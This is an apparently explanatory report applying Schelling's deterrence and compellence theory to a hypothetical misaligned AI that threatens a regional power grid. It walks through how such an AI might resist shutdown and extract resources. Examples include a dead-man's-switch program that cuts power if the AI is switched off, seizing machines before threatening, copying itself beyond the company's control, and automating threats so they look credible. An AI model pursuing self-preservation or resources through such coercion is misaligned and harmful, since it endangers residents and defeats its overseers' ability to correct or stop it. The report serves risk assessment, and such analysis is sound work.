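# Compellence and deterrence when an AI threatens infrastructure

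## What the two kinds of threat are, and the case considered here

Coercion means getting someone to choose what you want by threatening harm. Deterrence is a threat meant to keep the target from doing something it has not yet done. Compellence is a threat meant to make the target do something, or stop something it is already doing. The American economist Thomas Schelling drew this distinction in the 1960s, mostly with nuclear-armed governments in mind, and scholars of war and diplomacy still use it.

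The distinction also applies to a newer worry, that an AI system could get into the controls of a power grid or waterworks and bargain by threatening to do damage there. The AI might try to deter people from shutting it down, or to compel them to give it computing power or legal protection. Schelling thought compellence was usually harder than deterrence. Few people have written about such an AI, so judgements about it have to rely on older work about governments, soldiers and criminals, which does not always fit well.

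### Taking, destroying and threatening

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling distinguished between "taking what you want and making someone give it to you". He called the first brute force and the second coercion. Brute force needs no cooperation from the other side, so it works on weeds and floods as well as on armies. Coercion depends on the victim's decision, so the victim must have something to lose and must be able to do what the coercer wants. In Schelling's example from unarmed combat, a man disabled by a good blow has to be dragged to jail, while a hold that hurts until he walks can make him go there himself.

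The same distinction applies to what an AI might do. An AI that breaks into a data centre and runs its own programs on the machines has taken computing power. An AI that gets the owner to hand over the machines by threatening a blackout has coerced the owner. If it simply causes the blackout and asks for nothing, there is nothing to negotiate, and engineers have to deal with the problem. Some things cannot be taken at all. Legal protection, for example, exists only if a court or a legislature grants it.

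Schelling argued that the power to hurt works best when held in reserve, unlike brute force, which succeeds when it is used. Yielding can't undo a past blackout, so only the prospect of more blackouts gives the victim a reason to yield. The lack of damage so far is therefore poor evidence that nobody is applying pressure, since it may mean the pressure is working.

Coercion also requires that a bargain be possible. Schelling pointed out that a coercer whose greatest pleasure was the victim's pain would simply inflict it. A bargain is possible when the coercer cares more about what the victim can do for it than about the victim's suffering, and when giving in would be less bad for the victim than the harm. An AI that wants something only its developer can provide, and has no interest in blackouts themselves, fits that description rather well.

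Schelling put the condition in words, but it is easy to write down. Let C be what giving in would cost the target and H the harm it faces. Let p be the chance of that harm if the target refuses, and q the chance of the same harm if it gives in. On average, refusing costs pH and giving in costs C + qH, so a target that weighs only these costs gives in when

C < (p − q)H.

Most attention goes to H and p: how bad the blackout would be, and whether the AI could and would cause it. The term q matters just as much. It depends on the assurance, the promise, stated or implied, that the harm will not come if the target complies. Suppose refusal brings a 90% chance of a blackout and compliance still leaves an 80% chance. The threat then has only a tenth of H behind it, however frightening the 90% sounds. And if the harm is coming regardless, p equals q and the target has no reason to do anything for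 the coercer. (Real targets also count what giving in would invite later, which the formula leaves out unless C includes it.)

### Deterrence, and a word for the other thing

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960, described deterrence as persuading a potential enemy that avoiding certain courses of action is in its own interest. In *Coercion Theory*, a guide for soldiers and officials, the historian Tami Davis Biddle (2020) gave the everyday example of a sign outside a house that advertises a burglar alarm. The householder puts up the sign and waits, and if the sign works, nothing happens.

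Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* (1966), another chapter of *Arms and Influence*, illustrates compellence with a landlord who wants a tenant out. Manhandling the tenant's family and furniture into the street would be brute force and might start a fight, so the landlord turns off the water and electricity instead. Nobody is hurt on the first day, but the tenant has to live with candles and toilets that do not flush, and leaves once staying seems worse than going. Unlike the alarm, which threatens trouble if the burglar acts, the landlord starts the trouble himself and keeps it up until the tenant leaves.

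In 1966 Schelling offered the noun "compellence" for what the landlord is doing, "for want of a better word". He had used the adjective "compellent" in 1960, when he asked whether a threat that compels action differs from one that deters it. He rejected "coercion" because it also covers deterrence, and "intimidation" because it did not focus enough on the particular behaviour the coercer wants. "Compulsion" was acceptable, but its adjective, "compulsive", means something else. The political scientist J. David Singer had proposed "persuasion" and "dissuasion". Schelling liked the pair but thought "persuasive" would suggest that a threat was convincing, whatever its aim.

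Academics adopted the word "compellence" more consistently than others did. Biddle found that a draft of the US military's foundational doctrine used it for what Schelling called brute force, which is nearly the opposite of its original meaning. Readers of official threat assessments may therefore need to check which sense is meant. In this report, coercion includes both deterrence and compellence, but not brute force.

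### Why an AI might make threats, and why infrastructure

A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. These aims need not be malicious or strange. Developers train AI systems on examples and rewards, and a system can learn to pursue something that matched the reward in training but later departs from what people wanted. Researchers increasingly find it plausible that an AI could break away and pursue its own agenda, according to the Associated Press' *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026).

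Even if nobody knows an AI's aims, it is possible to guess at some of its demands, because some intermediate steps help with almost any aim. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later named it "instrumental convergence". For example, an AI whose only goal is to raise a shipping firm's profits can't do so after its developer switches it off, and could raise them faster with more computers or more money. The AI needs only a goal and some ability to plan to reach either conclusion, even if it has no fear of death or love of power.

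The argument describes a tendency and does not prove that any given system will act on it. A system that does only short tasks, or that gives heavy weight to human instructions, may never do so. Where the argument does hold, an AI could have reason to make both kinds of threat. It would need deterrence to keep people from shutting it down, and compellence to gain resources it cannot take itself.

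Critical infrastructure means systems such as electricity, water, hospitals and communications whose failure quickly harms many people. BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, notes that even a temporary loss of such services could cost lives or do severe economic damage. Much of the leverage comes from that speed, which leaves the target little time to find a way out. An intruder can also control how much damage a cyberattack does, from a short disruption to permanent harm, and so can cause a little, stop, and hold back the rest, which is not possible with a bomb under a dam. Ransomware is software that locks up a victim's computers until the victim pays. When it hit the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline, the company shut its supply lines and paid $4.4 million.

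Getting into a network is not enough to shut down a city's infrastructure. Operators separate control systems from office networks and install safety systems that go to a safe state when they fail. The intruders who caused blackouts in Ukraine spent months inside the grid's systems before a strike that took about half an hour. An AI that claims to have access may therefore be unable to carry out its threat.

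AI is shortening that distance, though it is hard to say by how much. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports on tests by the security company Frenos, which gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps of an attack. Three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others, which Frenos also placed at the frontier, managed between 17.9% and 31.9%. The models only had to write plans, with the background research supplied, and Frenos did not name them. Its researchers used a fairly simple set-up, though, and expect that better tools would raise the scores. The results make it believable that an AI could gain dangerous control over a grid, but they do not show how often one could turn a plan into a blackout.

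As of early December 2026, nobody has reported an AI holding infrastructure hostage on its own behalf. But AI agents did hack the AI company Hugging Face and three other firms, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### The grid case

In the invented case considered here, a company runs an advanced AI on its own machines. The AI is misaligned, but the company does not know how badly or what it wants to achieve. The AI has a foothold, meaning access that an intruder already holds and could use later, in the control systems of a regional grid operator, which is a separate business. The operator has confirmed that the access is real but cannot say how much damage it allows. There have been no outages. The company has become suspicious of the AI and is considering shutting it down, but has not begun. The AI then sends the company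 a message that makes the region's electricity supply conditional on what the company does next.

The AI is the coercer, and the company is the target, which must decide whether to yield. As far as the company knows, it can still stop the AI because no copies are running elsewhere. This keeps the case close to what has already happened. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) says that AI systems have already broken into other people's systems and broken out of containment, but still treats full escape as hypothetical.

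The AI has good reason to direct its threat at the company rather than the government, because a fast shutdown depends on the company. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power to a runaway AI at the speed required. Officials would first have to find the machines. Data centres also have backup power on site, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. If the company would not act voluntarily, the government's realistic route would be through the courts.

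The residents who would lose power are a separate party from the company being threatened. Schelling saw hostages as the purest form of the power to hurt, and the residents are hostages in this sense because their suffering matters to the AI only for its effect on the company. H in the formula is the harm as the target feels it, which can differ from the harm to the victims. Schelling noted that the 1940 air raids on London were pure violence to the people under them, but Churchill's government, which was not going to change its policy over a few casualties, experienced them largely as a drag on transport and work. A company that fears deaths, lawsuits and an angry government will feel most of the blackout's harm. If it expects the grid operator to take the blame, it will feel less, and the AI will have less bargaining power than the number of homes at risk would suggest.

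When someone assesses the message, the AI's demand deserves at least as much attention as the threatened blackout. "Do not shut me down" requires the company only to leave a switch alone, while "Give me computing power" requires it to act and raises questions of how much, by when and whether another demand will follow. The AI's foothold and the damage it could do are the same in both cases. If Schelling was right, though, the second demand is less likely to succeed, because a coercer who wants action usually has to move first, set a deadline and make clear where its demands end. The assessor has to work out which demand the AI has made and how hard it would be to extract by threat. A company that looks only at the size of the blackout could hand over computing power that the AI had little chance of extracting.

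## How to tell which kind of threat has been made

The wording of a message is a poor guide to the kind of threat it contains, because a coercer can phrase almost any demand as either deterrence or compellence. The political scientist David Baldwin, in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), pointed out that deterring the Russians from launching a nuclear attack could also be described as compelling them to do anything else. He made fun of the distinction with a pair of threats, "Breathe or I'll shoot" and "Don't breathe or I'll shoot", of which the first, which demands an action, is much easier to obey.

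Coercers also have a motive to choose the milder wording. Borghard (2021) noted in *Strategies of Coercion are Effective* that American policymakers usually talk about deterrence even when they are trying to change what another country does, possibly because they like to see the United States as a defender of the existing order. An AI that wanted to look reasonable would have a similar reason to write "leave me alone" rather than "do as I say".

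### Three questions about the facts

An assessor can get further by setting the wording aside and asking:

1. What happens if the target does nothing?
2. Has the act in question begun?
3. Who chose the baseline?

A target "does nothing", in the useful sense, if it carries on as it was going to before the message arrived. If that satisfies the coercer, the threat looks like deterrence. Doing nothing in this sense doesn't require literal inactivity. Baldwin observed that "Stop where you are" is not a simple instruction when a hijacker gives it to a pilot at 30,000 feet, and a company that leaves an AI running still has to pay for electricity and replace parts that fail. This definition mostly resolves Baldwin's puzzle about breathing, because a person who carries on as before is already breathing, and only "Don't breathe" requires a change.

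The act in question is whatever the coercer wants to prevent, stop or bring about. Scholars disagree about how to classify a threat made after the target has decided on an act but before it has begun. In 1950 the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, warned the United States not to cross the 38th parallel into North Korea. Washington had already approved the crossing, so some scholars treat his warning as compellence. Sechser (2011) left it out of the collection of compellent threats in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* because American forces had not yet crossed.

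The baseline is the situation against which "acting" and "not acting" are judged, and a coercer may have created it on the same day as the threat. When the two sides describe the normal situation differently, an assessor should record both descriptions.

A threat is deterrence when the target can satisfy the coercer by carrying on as it is and has not begun the act the coercer wants to prevent. It is compellence when the target would have to start something new or stop something already under way. For some demands, the answers to the three questions conflict, and those answers are more useful than a label. The table applies the questions to six demands in the grid case.

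| The AI's demand | If the company carries on as before | Has the act begun? | Baseline | Kind of threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not shut me down | The AI keeps running | No, the company is only considering it | Both sides start from a running AI | Deterrence |
| Cancel tonight's scheduled shutdown | The AI goes off tonight | No, but the company has decided on it | The AI starts from "running", the company from its schedule | Mixed |
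| Switch me back on | The AI stays off | The company has finished the shutdown but not begun a restart | The AI starts from "running", the company from "off" | Compellence |
| Stop training my successor | Training continues | Yes | The company starts from a training run in progress, the AI from the time before it | Compellence, in the form of a demand to stop |
| Grant me computing power | The AI gets no more than it has | No | Both sides start from the present allocation | Compellence |
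| Grant me legal protection | The law stays as it is | No | Both sides start from the present law | Compellence, but the company cannot deliver it alone |

An AI that is off, with no copies running elsewhere, cannot send messages or carry out threats. The demand "Switch me back on" therefore has force only if the AI left a program behind in the grid's systems, or if a person or another AI acts for it. The AI would probably announce such an arrangement beforehand, and the announcement would also work as a deterrent against the shutdown.

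If the AI demands legal protection, the company could at most sign a contract, lobby or support a lawsuit, so an assessor should work out which of these the AI would accept.

### The same words on different days

Suppose the AI sends the message "Leave me running" every day. On Monday the managers are still discussing a shutdown, so they can comply by leaving things as they are, and the threat is deterrence. On Wednesday they set an automatic timer for midnight on Friday. The message is the same, but to comply, somebody now has to cancel the timer. If engineers start closing down the AI's processes on Friday evening, the AI is asking them to stop. By Saturday the AI is off, and anyone still making the demand on its behalf wants the company to restart it.

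On Thursday, "leave me running" and "cancel the shutdown" are the same demand, although the first sounds like deterrence and the second like compellence. An assessor who relies on the wording may classify "leave me running" as deterrence and tell the managers that they can safely do nothing while they think. The shutdown would then go ahead when the timer runs out, and the company would have refused the demand without anyone deciding to.

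An assessor can also make the opposite mistake. An AI that has misread an internal email might write "cancel the shutdown" when the company has not scheduled one. An assessor who calls this compellence because of the word "cancel" will think the AI is asking for a concession, when the company is already doing what the AI wants.

How the shutdown would happen also matters. A timer shuts the AI down unless somebody intervenes. If the shutdown is only scheduled in an engineer's diary, the engineer can spare the AI by doing nothing, but will probably follow the order unless a manager withdraws it, so the manager still has to act. Sechser's treatment of Zhou's warning would put both cases outside compellence, because an approved plan has not yet changed anything. That is sensible for a researcher who needs to sort hundreds of crises consistently, but for a company with a timer running, it matters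 more that someone has to act before it goes off.

### Demands to stop

Schelling recognised that some threats fall between his two categories. In *The Art of Commitment* he wrote that a threat against continuing an activity has "some of the character of a compellent threat". The target has to change its behaviour, so the coercer must decide when the change is due, as with compellence, and may have to start applying pressure instead of waiting. The political scientist Alexander Downes, in a definition Biddle quotes, classes demands to stop an activity as compellence.

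Schelling thought that "how much" to demand, one of the usual difficulties of compellence, might not be a question when the activity to be stopped is easy to define. A government that objects to spy flights, or to fishing within twelve miles of its coast, can demand that they stop entirely. Support for insurgents is a harder case, because it is hard to observe and people can disagree about what counts as support. An AI's demand to "stop training my successor" is more like the insurgent case. The company would have to know which future system the AI regards as its successor, and whether the AI objects only to the main training run or also to collecting data and testing smaller models.

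J. David Singer had already proposed a finer scheme in *Inter-Nation Influence* (1963). As Schelling summarised it, Singer distinguished whether the coercer wants the target to act or abstain, whether the target is acting or abstaining now, and whether it would probably go on that way without any threat or offer. With two possible answers to each, there are eight combinations. (Singer also separated threats from offers, and both of these from penalties and rewards that somebody actually delivers.)

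Singer's scheme includes a forecast of what the company would do without the threat, which separates two demands that otherwise look alike. With both "do not shut me down" and "cancel tonight's scheduled shutdown", the AI asks the company to abstain from something it is not yet doing. An undecided company may well leave the AI on anyway, but one that has scheduled the shutdown will not. When the AI says "stop training my successor", it asks the company to abstain from something it is doing and would continue to do. When the AI demands computing power, it asks for something the company is not doing and probably would not do.

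Singer's scheme also includes a target that is already behaving as the coercer wants and will probably continue. The coercer may still want to reinforce that behaviour. An AI might threaten a company that was not considering shutting it down, find itself still running a month later, and conclude that the threat had worked.

Baldwin centred his criticism of Schelling on a similar forecast. He called the chance that the target would have done the thing anyway its "autonomous probability". In his view, people say "deterrence" when a coercer tries to prevent something that was already unlikely, such as a nuclear attack, and "compellence" when a coercer tries to bring about something unlikely, such as South Africa's government giving up white rule. Naturally, compellence is then harder. If so, an AI trying to deter a company that is about to shut it down could have a harder task than one demanding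 a little computing power that the company would have provided on request.

Baldwin added that this probability is not the same as the threat's chance of success. A target that dislikes the coercer may refuse because the coercer asked. A company that was inclined to keep its AI running could easily decide to shut it down after reading a threat to the electricity supply.

Baldwin concluded that scholars should be wary of the whole distinction between deterrence and compellence. That goes too far for someone advising the company, because even if he was right about the relative difficulty of the two, the managers still need to know whether somebody has to cancel a timer tonight. But his argument is a good reason to estimate what the company would have done without the threat, rather than rely on the label alone.

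### Whose normal?

Whether a threat counts as deterrence or compellence can depend on the baseline, as a long academic dispute shows. The political scientists Paul Huth and Bruce Russett compiled cases in which one state tried to prevent an attack on another, and used them to study when deterrence works. Lebow and Stein (1990), in *Deterrence*, re-examined the cases and argued that many were misclassified. In one example, Americans saw their country's threats against China in the 1950s as protecting Taiwan from attack. According to Sechser's account of the argument, Beijing saw them as an attempt to force China to accept the division of its own country. Lebow and Stein made a similar argument about 1903, when the United States threatened to protect Panama, which had just broken away from Colombia. Colombia only had to refrain from invading, but that meant accepting the loss of Panama.

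The Modern War Institute at West Point notes that a threat against any challenge to the status quo in effect compels others to accept it. The target may find this provocative if the status quo works against it.

Huth and Russett (1990) rejected the criticism in their reply, *Testing Deterrence Theory*, and complained that their critics' definition of compellence kept shifting. They also argued that several of the disputed crises, including Britain's confrontation with Turkey in 1922, involved both deterrence and compellence. Biddle gives a clear example of both from the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, when the United States sent troops to deter Iraq from entering Saudi Arabia and later bombed Iraq largely to compel it to leave Kuwait.

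Huth and Russett used "attacker" to mean only the state that made the first military move or verbal threat, and conceded that "initiator" might have been a better word. They also needed a rule for deciding when an attack had begun. Huth had removed some cases from the list because the defender made its threats only after the fighting had passed a threshold of 200 to 250 deaths. By then, on their definition, the defender was trying to compel the attacker to stop. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it let different people classify a case the same way. A company could similarly agree that a shutdown begins when the first engineer withdraws the AI's access to its machines.

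Fearon (2002) observed that the two camps defined deterrence the same way, and attributed their different findings to disagreement over how to apply the definition. Two careful people at the company could likewise share a definition and still classify the AI's message differently.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows how the same act can look different to each side. Schelling described the American position as deterrence until the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba, and compellence once the United States had to get them out. Lebow and Stein noted that the Soviet Union had placed them there partly to deter an expected American invasion. Similarly, the company could see an AI's foothold in the grid as an intrusion that someone must end, while the AI might regard it as insurance against a shutdown.

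### When the AI has already taken the computing power

Sechser tried to avoid these disagreements by looking at what had physically changed. Under his rule, a threat is compellent only if the coercer demands a material change in the status quo. A demand that the other side accept something the coercer has already seized counts as deterrence, because the target can comply by doing nothing. In 1996, for example, Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on a disputed island, called Imia in Greek and Kardak in Turkish, and warning each other to drop their claims. Sechser did not count these incidents as compellent threats because the seizures came before the demands. He accepted that a target might feel compelled in such a case, and said that his definition implied no judgement about rightful ownership.

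Suppose the AI has moved its own programs onto 500 machines that the company had set aside for other work. It writes, "Do not take these machines back, or the power goes off." By Sechser's rule, this is deterrence. If the AI had used the same threat to demand the machines before taking them, the threat would have been compellence. The company loses the same machines if it gives in to either threat, so C, the cost of giving in, is the same.

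The rule does reflect a real advantage in the AI's position. Before the seizure, the AI needed someone at the company to give it the machines. Afterwards, it only needs people to leave things as they are, and the company has to decide whether to act against it while the electricity supply is under threat. Schelling observed that the advantage often goes to the side that arranges the status quo in its favour. An assessor who called the threat compellence simply because the company owns the machines would underestimate the strength of the AI's position, and might miss why an AI would prefer to seize the machines before making a threat.

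Managers who hear "deterrence" may think the AI is only defending itself, when it is defending something it stole. Sechser's rule helps establish who has to act next, but it is not a reason to let the AI keep the machines.

The rule is also harder to apply to computers than to islands, because a flag stays where it is without the previous owner's help, while the machines need the company's electricity, cooling and repairs. Whether the threat is deterrent or compellent therefore depends on what the company's systems do by default. If unauthorised programs keep running until somebody removes them, the AI can keep the machines as long as nobody acts, and the threat is deterrent. If a nightly routine removes such programs, the AI has to make the company suspend the routine, and the threat is compellent. It is also compellent if permission to use the machines lapses unless somebody renews it.

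The AI might also demand something else, such as the administrator passwords for the 500 machines. Sechser counted several demands backed by one threat as a single episode, which makes sense for counting crises. The company should consider each demand separately, because it can leave the machines alone for the moment and still refuse to hand over the passwords.

An AI could reach the same position by compellence instead of theft. An Atlantic Council paper on American strategy points out that a coercer whose demand succeeds can go back to deterrence to protect the new status quo. If the company gave up the 500 machines under threat, the AI's next message might again be "Do not take these machines back". An assessor who saw only that message would call it deterrence and could miss that the company had already given in.

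## Who must move first, by when, and how far

Most of Schelling's reasons for thinking compellence harder concern how a threat has to work, not how much harm lies behind it.

### Who has to move

In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling explained the difference between deterrence and compellence with two cars. A driver who parks across a road can block another car by staying there, because a collision will happen only if the approaching driver causes it. The approaching driver has a harder job if he wants the road cleared. He can threaten to ram the parked car, but the other driver knows he can still brake. To be convincing, he has to go too fast to stop, yet leave the other driver enough time to start the engine and get out of the way. He may not be able to do both if the parked car takes longer to start than his takes to stop.

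The law may hold one party responsible for an accident because it had the "last clear chance" to prevent it, when the other party no longer could. In a contest of threats, each side would rather leave that chance to the other. The Greek commander Xenophon once placed his soldiers with their backs to an impassable ravine. They could not retreat, so the enemy had to decide whether there would be a fight, which can be enough to deter an advance. To force an enemy back, Schelling wrote, a commander would have to make his own troops go forward by setting fire to the grass behind them, with the wind blowing towards the enemy.

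In the grid case, an AI that wants to stay on could leave a program in the grid's systems that cuts the power if the AI stops sending it a signal. After announcing the program, the AI would only have to wait, and the company would trigger the blackout itself by shutting the AI down.

If the AI demands 500 machines instead, the managers can ignore the demand, and nothing happens until the AI acts. It then has to decide whether to cut the power, knowing that a blackout would give the company a strong reason to shut it down. The managers can work this out too, so they have grounds to doubt the threat.

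*Framing Compellent Strategies* (Treverton, 2000), a RAND study of American attempts to coerce other states, points out that a compeller, as the side that moves first, may be blamed for upsetting the status quo and for any violence that follows. NATO was in this position in Kosovo in 1999, when it had to take the initiative to get Serbian troops out.

### How long the pressure lasts

A deterrent threat can be far larger than what it protects would justify, because if it works, nobody carries it out. A compellent threat of the same size is much less useful. Someone who threatens to throw a large bomb unless other people move will not convince them until he throws it, and by then the damage is done. Schelling gives a smaller example from the film *A High Wind in Jamaica*. A pirate captain holds a knife to a captive's throat to make him say where the money is. The captive stays silent, and the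 mate laughs because a dead man cannot tell them anything. The captain then puts the knife away and tries something else.

A compeller often has to apply the punishment until the target complies, whereas a deterrer threatens to apply it if the target does what it was warned not to do. The compeller therefore needs a form of pressure that it can start, tolerate for as long as the target holds out, and then stop.

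In *Strategy with a Random Ingredient*, part of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagined a driver whose hitchhiker has pulled a gun. The driver presses the accelerator to the floor and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker has no reason to believe this until the car is going dangerously fast, and from then on they may crash before he has understood the demand and complied. The driver therefore needs a speed at which a crash is possible but not likely. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty and certain to crash at sixty, the threat would not be credible, because the hitchhiker would know that the driver would never choose to reach sixty.

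Compellence may require pressure over a long period. Treverton found that American attempts were usually long campaigns, although theorists tended to write about single threats and single responses. The United States was still dealing with Saddam Hussein almost a decade after the Gulf War. When NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in 1999, its members struggled to imagine that their three-phase plan might fail to make Slobodan Milosevic negotiate.

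An AI that wants computing power from a company could black out the region and keep the power off until the company gives in. But the grid operator's engineers would probably disconnect the affected controls, run what they could by hand and search for the AI's access to the system, so the AI's leverage would shrink with each day of the outage. A long blackout could also threaten the AI's own electricity supply. Destroying equipment such as large transformers would cause longer-lasting harm, but the AI could not then offer to undo it.

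### By when

A compellent threat needs a deadline because otherwise, in Schelling's words, "tomorrow never comes", whereas a deterrent threat needs none because the target decides when, if ever, to cross the line. Schelling added that too little time makes compliance impossible and too much makes it unnecessary. The deadline also has to fit the demand. He noted that it would have been useless to threaten to bomb Cuba next Thursday unless the Russians were out by next month.

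A deadline does not show that the coercer is serious. *The Use and Utility of Ultimata in Coercive Diplomacy*, Tim Sweijs's study of 87 ultimatums issued between 1920 and 2020, sorts them into four types, including the bluff.

How much time is enough depends on who has to comply. The following times are rough guesses:

- **A utility.** An engineer in the grid operator's control room can open or close a switch within minutes. Installing equipment, or safely changing how the control systems work, would probably take weeks.
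- **A company board.** Directors can meet by phone within hours. They would want to hear from engineers, lawyers and the police before giving computing power to an AI that is threatening them, so a decision in less than a day or two seems unlikely. Handing over spare machines might then take hours, and buying new ones months.
- **A legislature.** Somebody has to draft a law, and a majority has to pass it, often in two chambers. That could take days or weeks in a real emergency but would more often take months or years.

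Schelling warned against treating a government as if it were one person who only has to change his mind. Japan's surrender in 1945 required shifts of authority within its government as well as changes of mind. A company is simpler, but its head of security may be desperate to give in but have no say over computing power.

Some demands take longer to meet than any crisis can last. Schelling wrote that the coercer may then have to take a pledge or a hostage first and use it to enforce the rest. He cited the British, who bombed villages to stop tribes from raiding, after warning the inhabitants so that they could leave. The terms included a fine and human hostages, apparently in part so that the British could enforce good behaviour later without bombing again. An AI that wants legal protection could start by asking for something the company can deliver the same evening, such as a copy of the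 AI on machines the company does not control. The managers might see this as a small step towards the real demand, but it would take away their ability to stop the AI.

The time needed to comply also limits how severe a threat can usefully be. Suppose the AI has started a program that has a fixed chance of causing a blackout each day and runs for ten days unless the company finishes complying sooner. In the condition C < (p − q)H, p is the chance of a blackout if the company refuses and q is the chance if it complies. q is above zero because the program keeps running while the company is complying.

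| Daily chance of a blackout | Total chance if the company refuses | If it complies after one day | If it complies after seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 2% | 13% |
| 20% | 89% | 20% | 79% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 50% | 99.2% |

If the risk of a blackout is 50% a day, a company that needs a week to comply will almost certainly have one even if it complies. Complying lowers its risk by less than one percentage point, compared with about five points at 2% a day and ten at 20%. Even a company that can comply in a day has less reason to do so at 50% than at 20%. Schelling argued more generally, without these figures, that too large a threat may be merely superfluous in deterrence but can defeat its own purpose when the risk begins before the target has complied.

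Deadlines may also affect how an AI behaves. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three AI models play the leaders of rival states in 21 simulated nuclear crises, 12 of which had a time limit. On a scale where 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war, the median peak escalation by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was 175 in the open-ended games and 900 in the games with a time limit. Half of the games with a limit ended within two turns of it. The scenarios differed in other ways too, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline. If an AI finds out that a company has scheduled its shutdown for midnight on Friday, it has a deadline, and calm behavior earlier that week is weak evidence of how it will behave on Friday evening.

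### How far

"Leave me alone" is a fairly complete instruction, but "go back" leaves open how far, and "cooperate" has no natural stopping point. A deterrer's preparations often make the limits clear, because a trip-wire shows where the forbidden ground begins. It was clear what the American garrison in West Berlin was there to resist. Schelling contrasted it with an imagined Western expedition to relieve Budapest in 1956, when Soviet forces were crushing the Hungarian uprising. The Soviets would have had to guess whether, if they gave way, the expedition would stop at the city or go on to free all of Hungary.

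A compeller can make its demand clearer by choosing pressure connected to that demand. *The Art of Commitment* uses the example of an airline that flies to Berlin. If the Soviets harassed its planes in the Berlin air corridor, the airline could infer that the harassment would end if it stopped flying there. If they harassed its planes over the Pacific and explained that Berlin was the reason, the airline might well wonder what else they would demand.

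The AI's threat to the grid is connected to its demand not to be shut down if the shutdown itself would set off the blackout. A regional blackout has no such connection to a demand for computing power. The AI could use the same threat to demand 5,000 machines instead of 500, or money instead of machines, so the company has only the AI's word for where the demand ends.

Coercers sometimes demand a result and leave the target to find a way of producing it. Compliance is then harder to judge than when they demand a specific action. A country told to reduce corruption, for example, may try and fail, or may succeed by luck without trying. If an AI tells a company to transfer 500 machines by noon, both sides can check whether the company has done it. If the AI says "Make sure nobody ever shuts me down", the company cannot guarantee that result, since a court or a later management could decide otherwise,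 and the AI could claim at any time that the company had failed to comply.

### Where the contrast softens

Schelling said that the contrast between passive deterrence and active compellence "should not be pressed too far". Sometimes an attacker does not believe a deterrent threat until he has begun to attack and met resistance. The defender may be unable to block the attack but can still hurt him enough that he gives it up. This works only if the attack takes time. An AI trying to deter its own shutdown could cause a small outage to show that its threat was real if the shutdown took a day, but not if it took two seconds.

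A change in the target's plans can turn deterrence into compellence, as with the company's shutdown timer. The United States tried for more than twenty years to keep India from testing another nuclear weapon. Treverton thought that as India became more determined to test, the American task changed from deterring a test to compelling India to abandon a plan it had already made.

Compellers can also gain some of the advantages of waiting. A blockade does little harm at first, and the harm grows slowly. The target must choose whether to run the blockade or put up with it, and the blockading side never has to decide at any single moment to cause a disaster. Schelling's landlord relies on the same slow pressure.

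In June 1945, French troops held a part of northern Italy that France hoped to annex, and they announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as hostile. President Truman left them in place but told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. The army depended completely on those supplies, so it withdrew.

The American naval blockade of Cuba in 1962 could not remove the missiles already there. But once the ships were in place they could wait, and the Soviet government had about 48 hours to decide whether its own ships should risk a collision. The United States had found a compellent threat that left the Soviet government the last clear chance to avoid a collision, and Schelling attributed this partly to luck.

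The approaching driver could be even gentler by rolling up slowly and nudging the parked car, breaking a light and cracking some paint. If the other driver gives way, he can keep pushing. If not, he can stop and blame his chauffeur. An AI could do something similar by causing a brief flicker in the supply that looks like an equipment fault. But the company might believe it was a fault and feel no pressure.

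Once a fight has started, the difference between deterrence and compellence may disappear. If the AI is cutting the power while engineers are shutting the AI down, each side is trying to make the other stop. Schelling thought the original owner of what is in dispute might still have one advantage, because the old boundary defines what the owner wants. The demand that the AI get out of the grid is clearer than most demands the AI could make.

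### What an AI could automate

*The Art of Commitment* describes an ideal compellent action. It does little harm if the target complies and great harm if not, and it gives the target enough time to comply. The coercer cannot call it off once it has begun, but it stops automatically when the target complies, and the target understands all this. Schelling found it hard to name an important example between states, because governments can rarely commit themselves so firmly.

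Schelling imagined a little black box with a roulette wheel inside. Each day it would have a known chance of starting a total war, and it would keep running until the Soviet Union met his demands. He suggested that a more automatic box might be less risky, since the Soviets would have less reason to prolong the danger by testing his nerve.

Software makes it easier to build a device that carries out a threat automatically. An AI could leave a program in the grid that cuts the power at noon on Friday unless 500 machines have been added to its account. The AI would then have no further decision to make, and the company would have the last chance to prevent the outage. This removes much of the disadvantage a compeller faces in having to take the initiative, provided the company believes that the program exists and that the AI cannot cancel it. This is hard to prove, because showing the company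 the program would help the operator find and remove it, but if the AI shows nothing, the company cannot tell whether it is bluffing.

The experiments in *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) give some idea of how people react to automated threats. British respondents were asked to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against its forces there. In one version President Putin would make the final decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. In the first sample, of 800 members of the public, respondents thought Russia was about 12 percentage points more likely to carry out the automated threat. They also thought an accidental launch was about 13 points more likely, even if NATO complied. In the formula, p and q therefore rose by about the same amount, so automation should have added almost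 nothing to the reasons for giving in.

People did not quite reason that way. When the threat was automated, 20% strongly opposed defying Russia, compared with 11% when it was not. In a second public sample, which read milder wording, the difference in willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant. Automation did not significantly change how likely 117 members of the British parliament thought a strike was, but they were about nine points less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggested that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when the threat was automated, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer.

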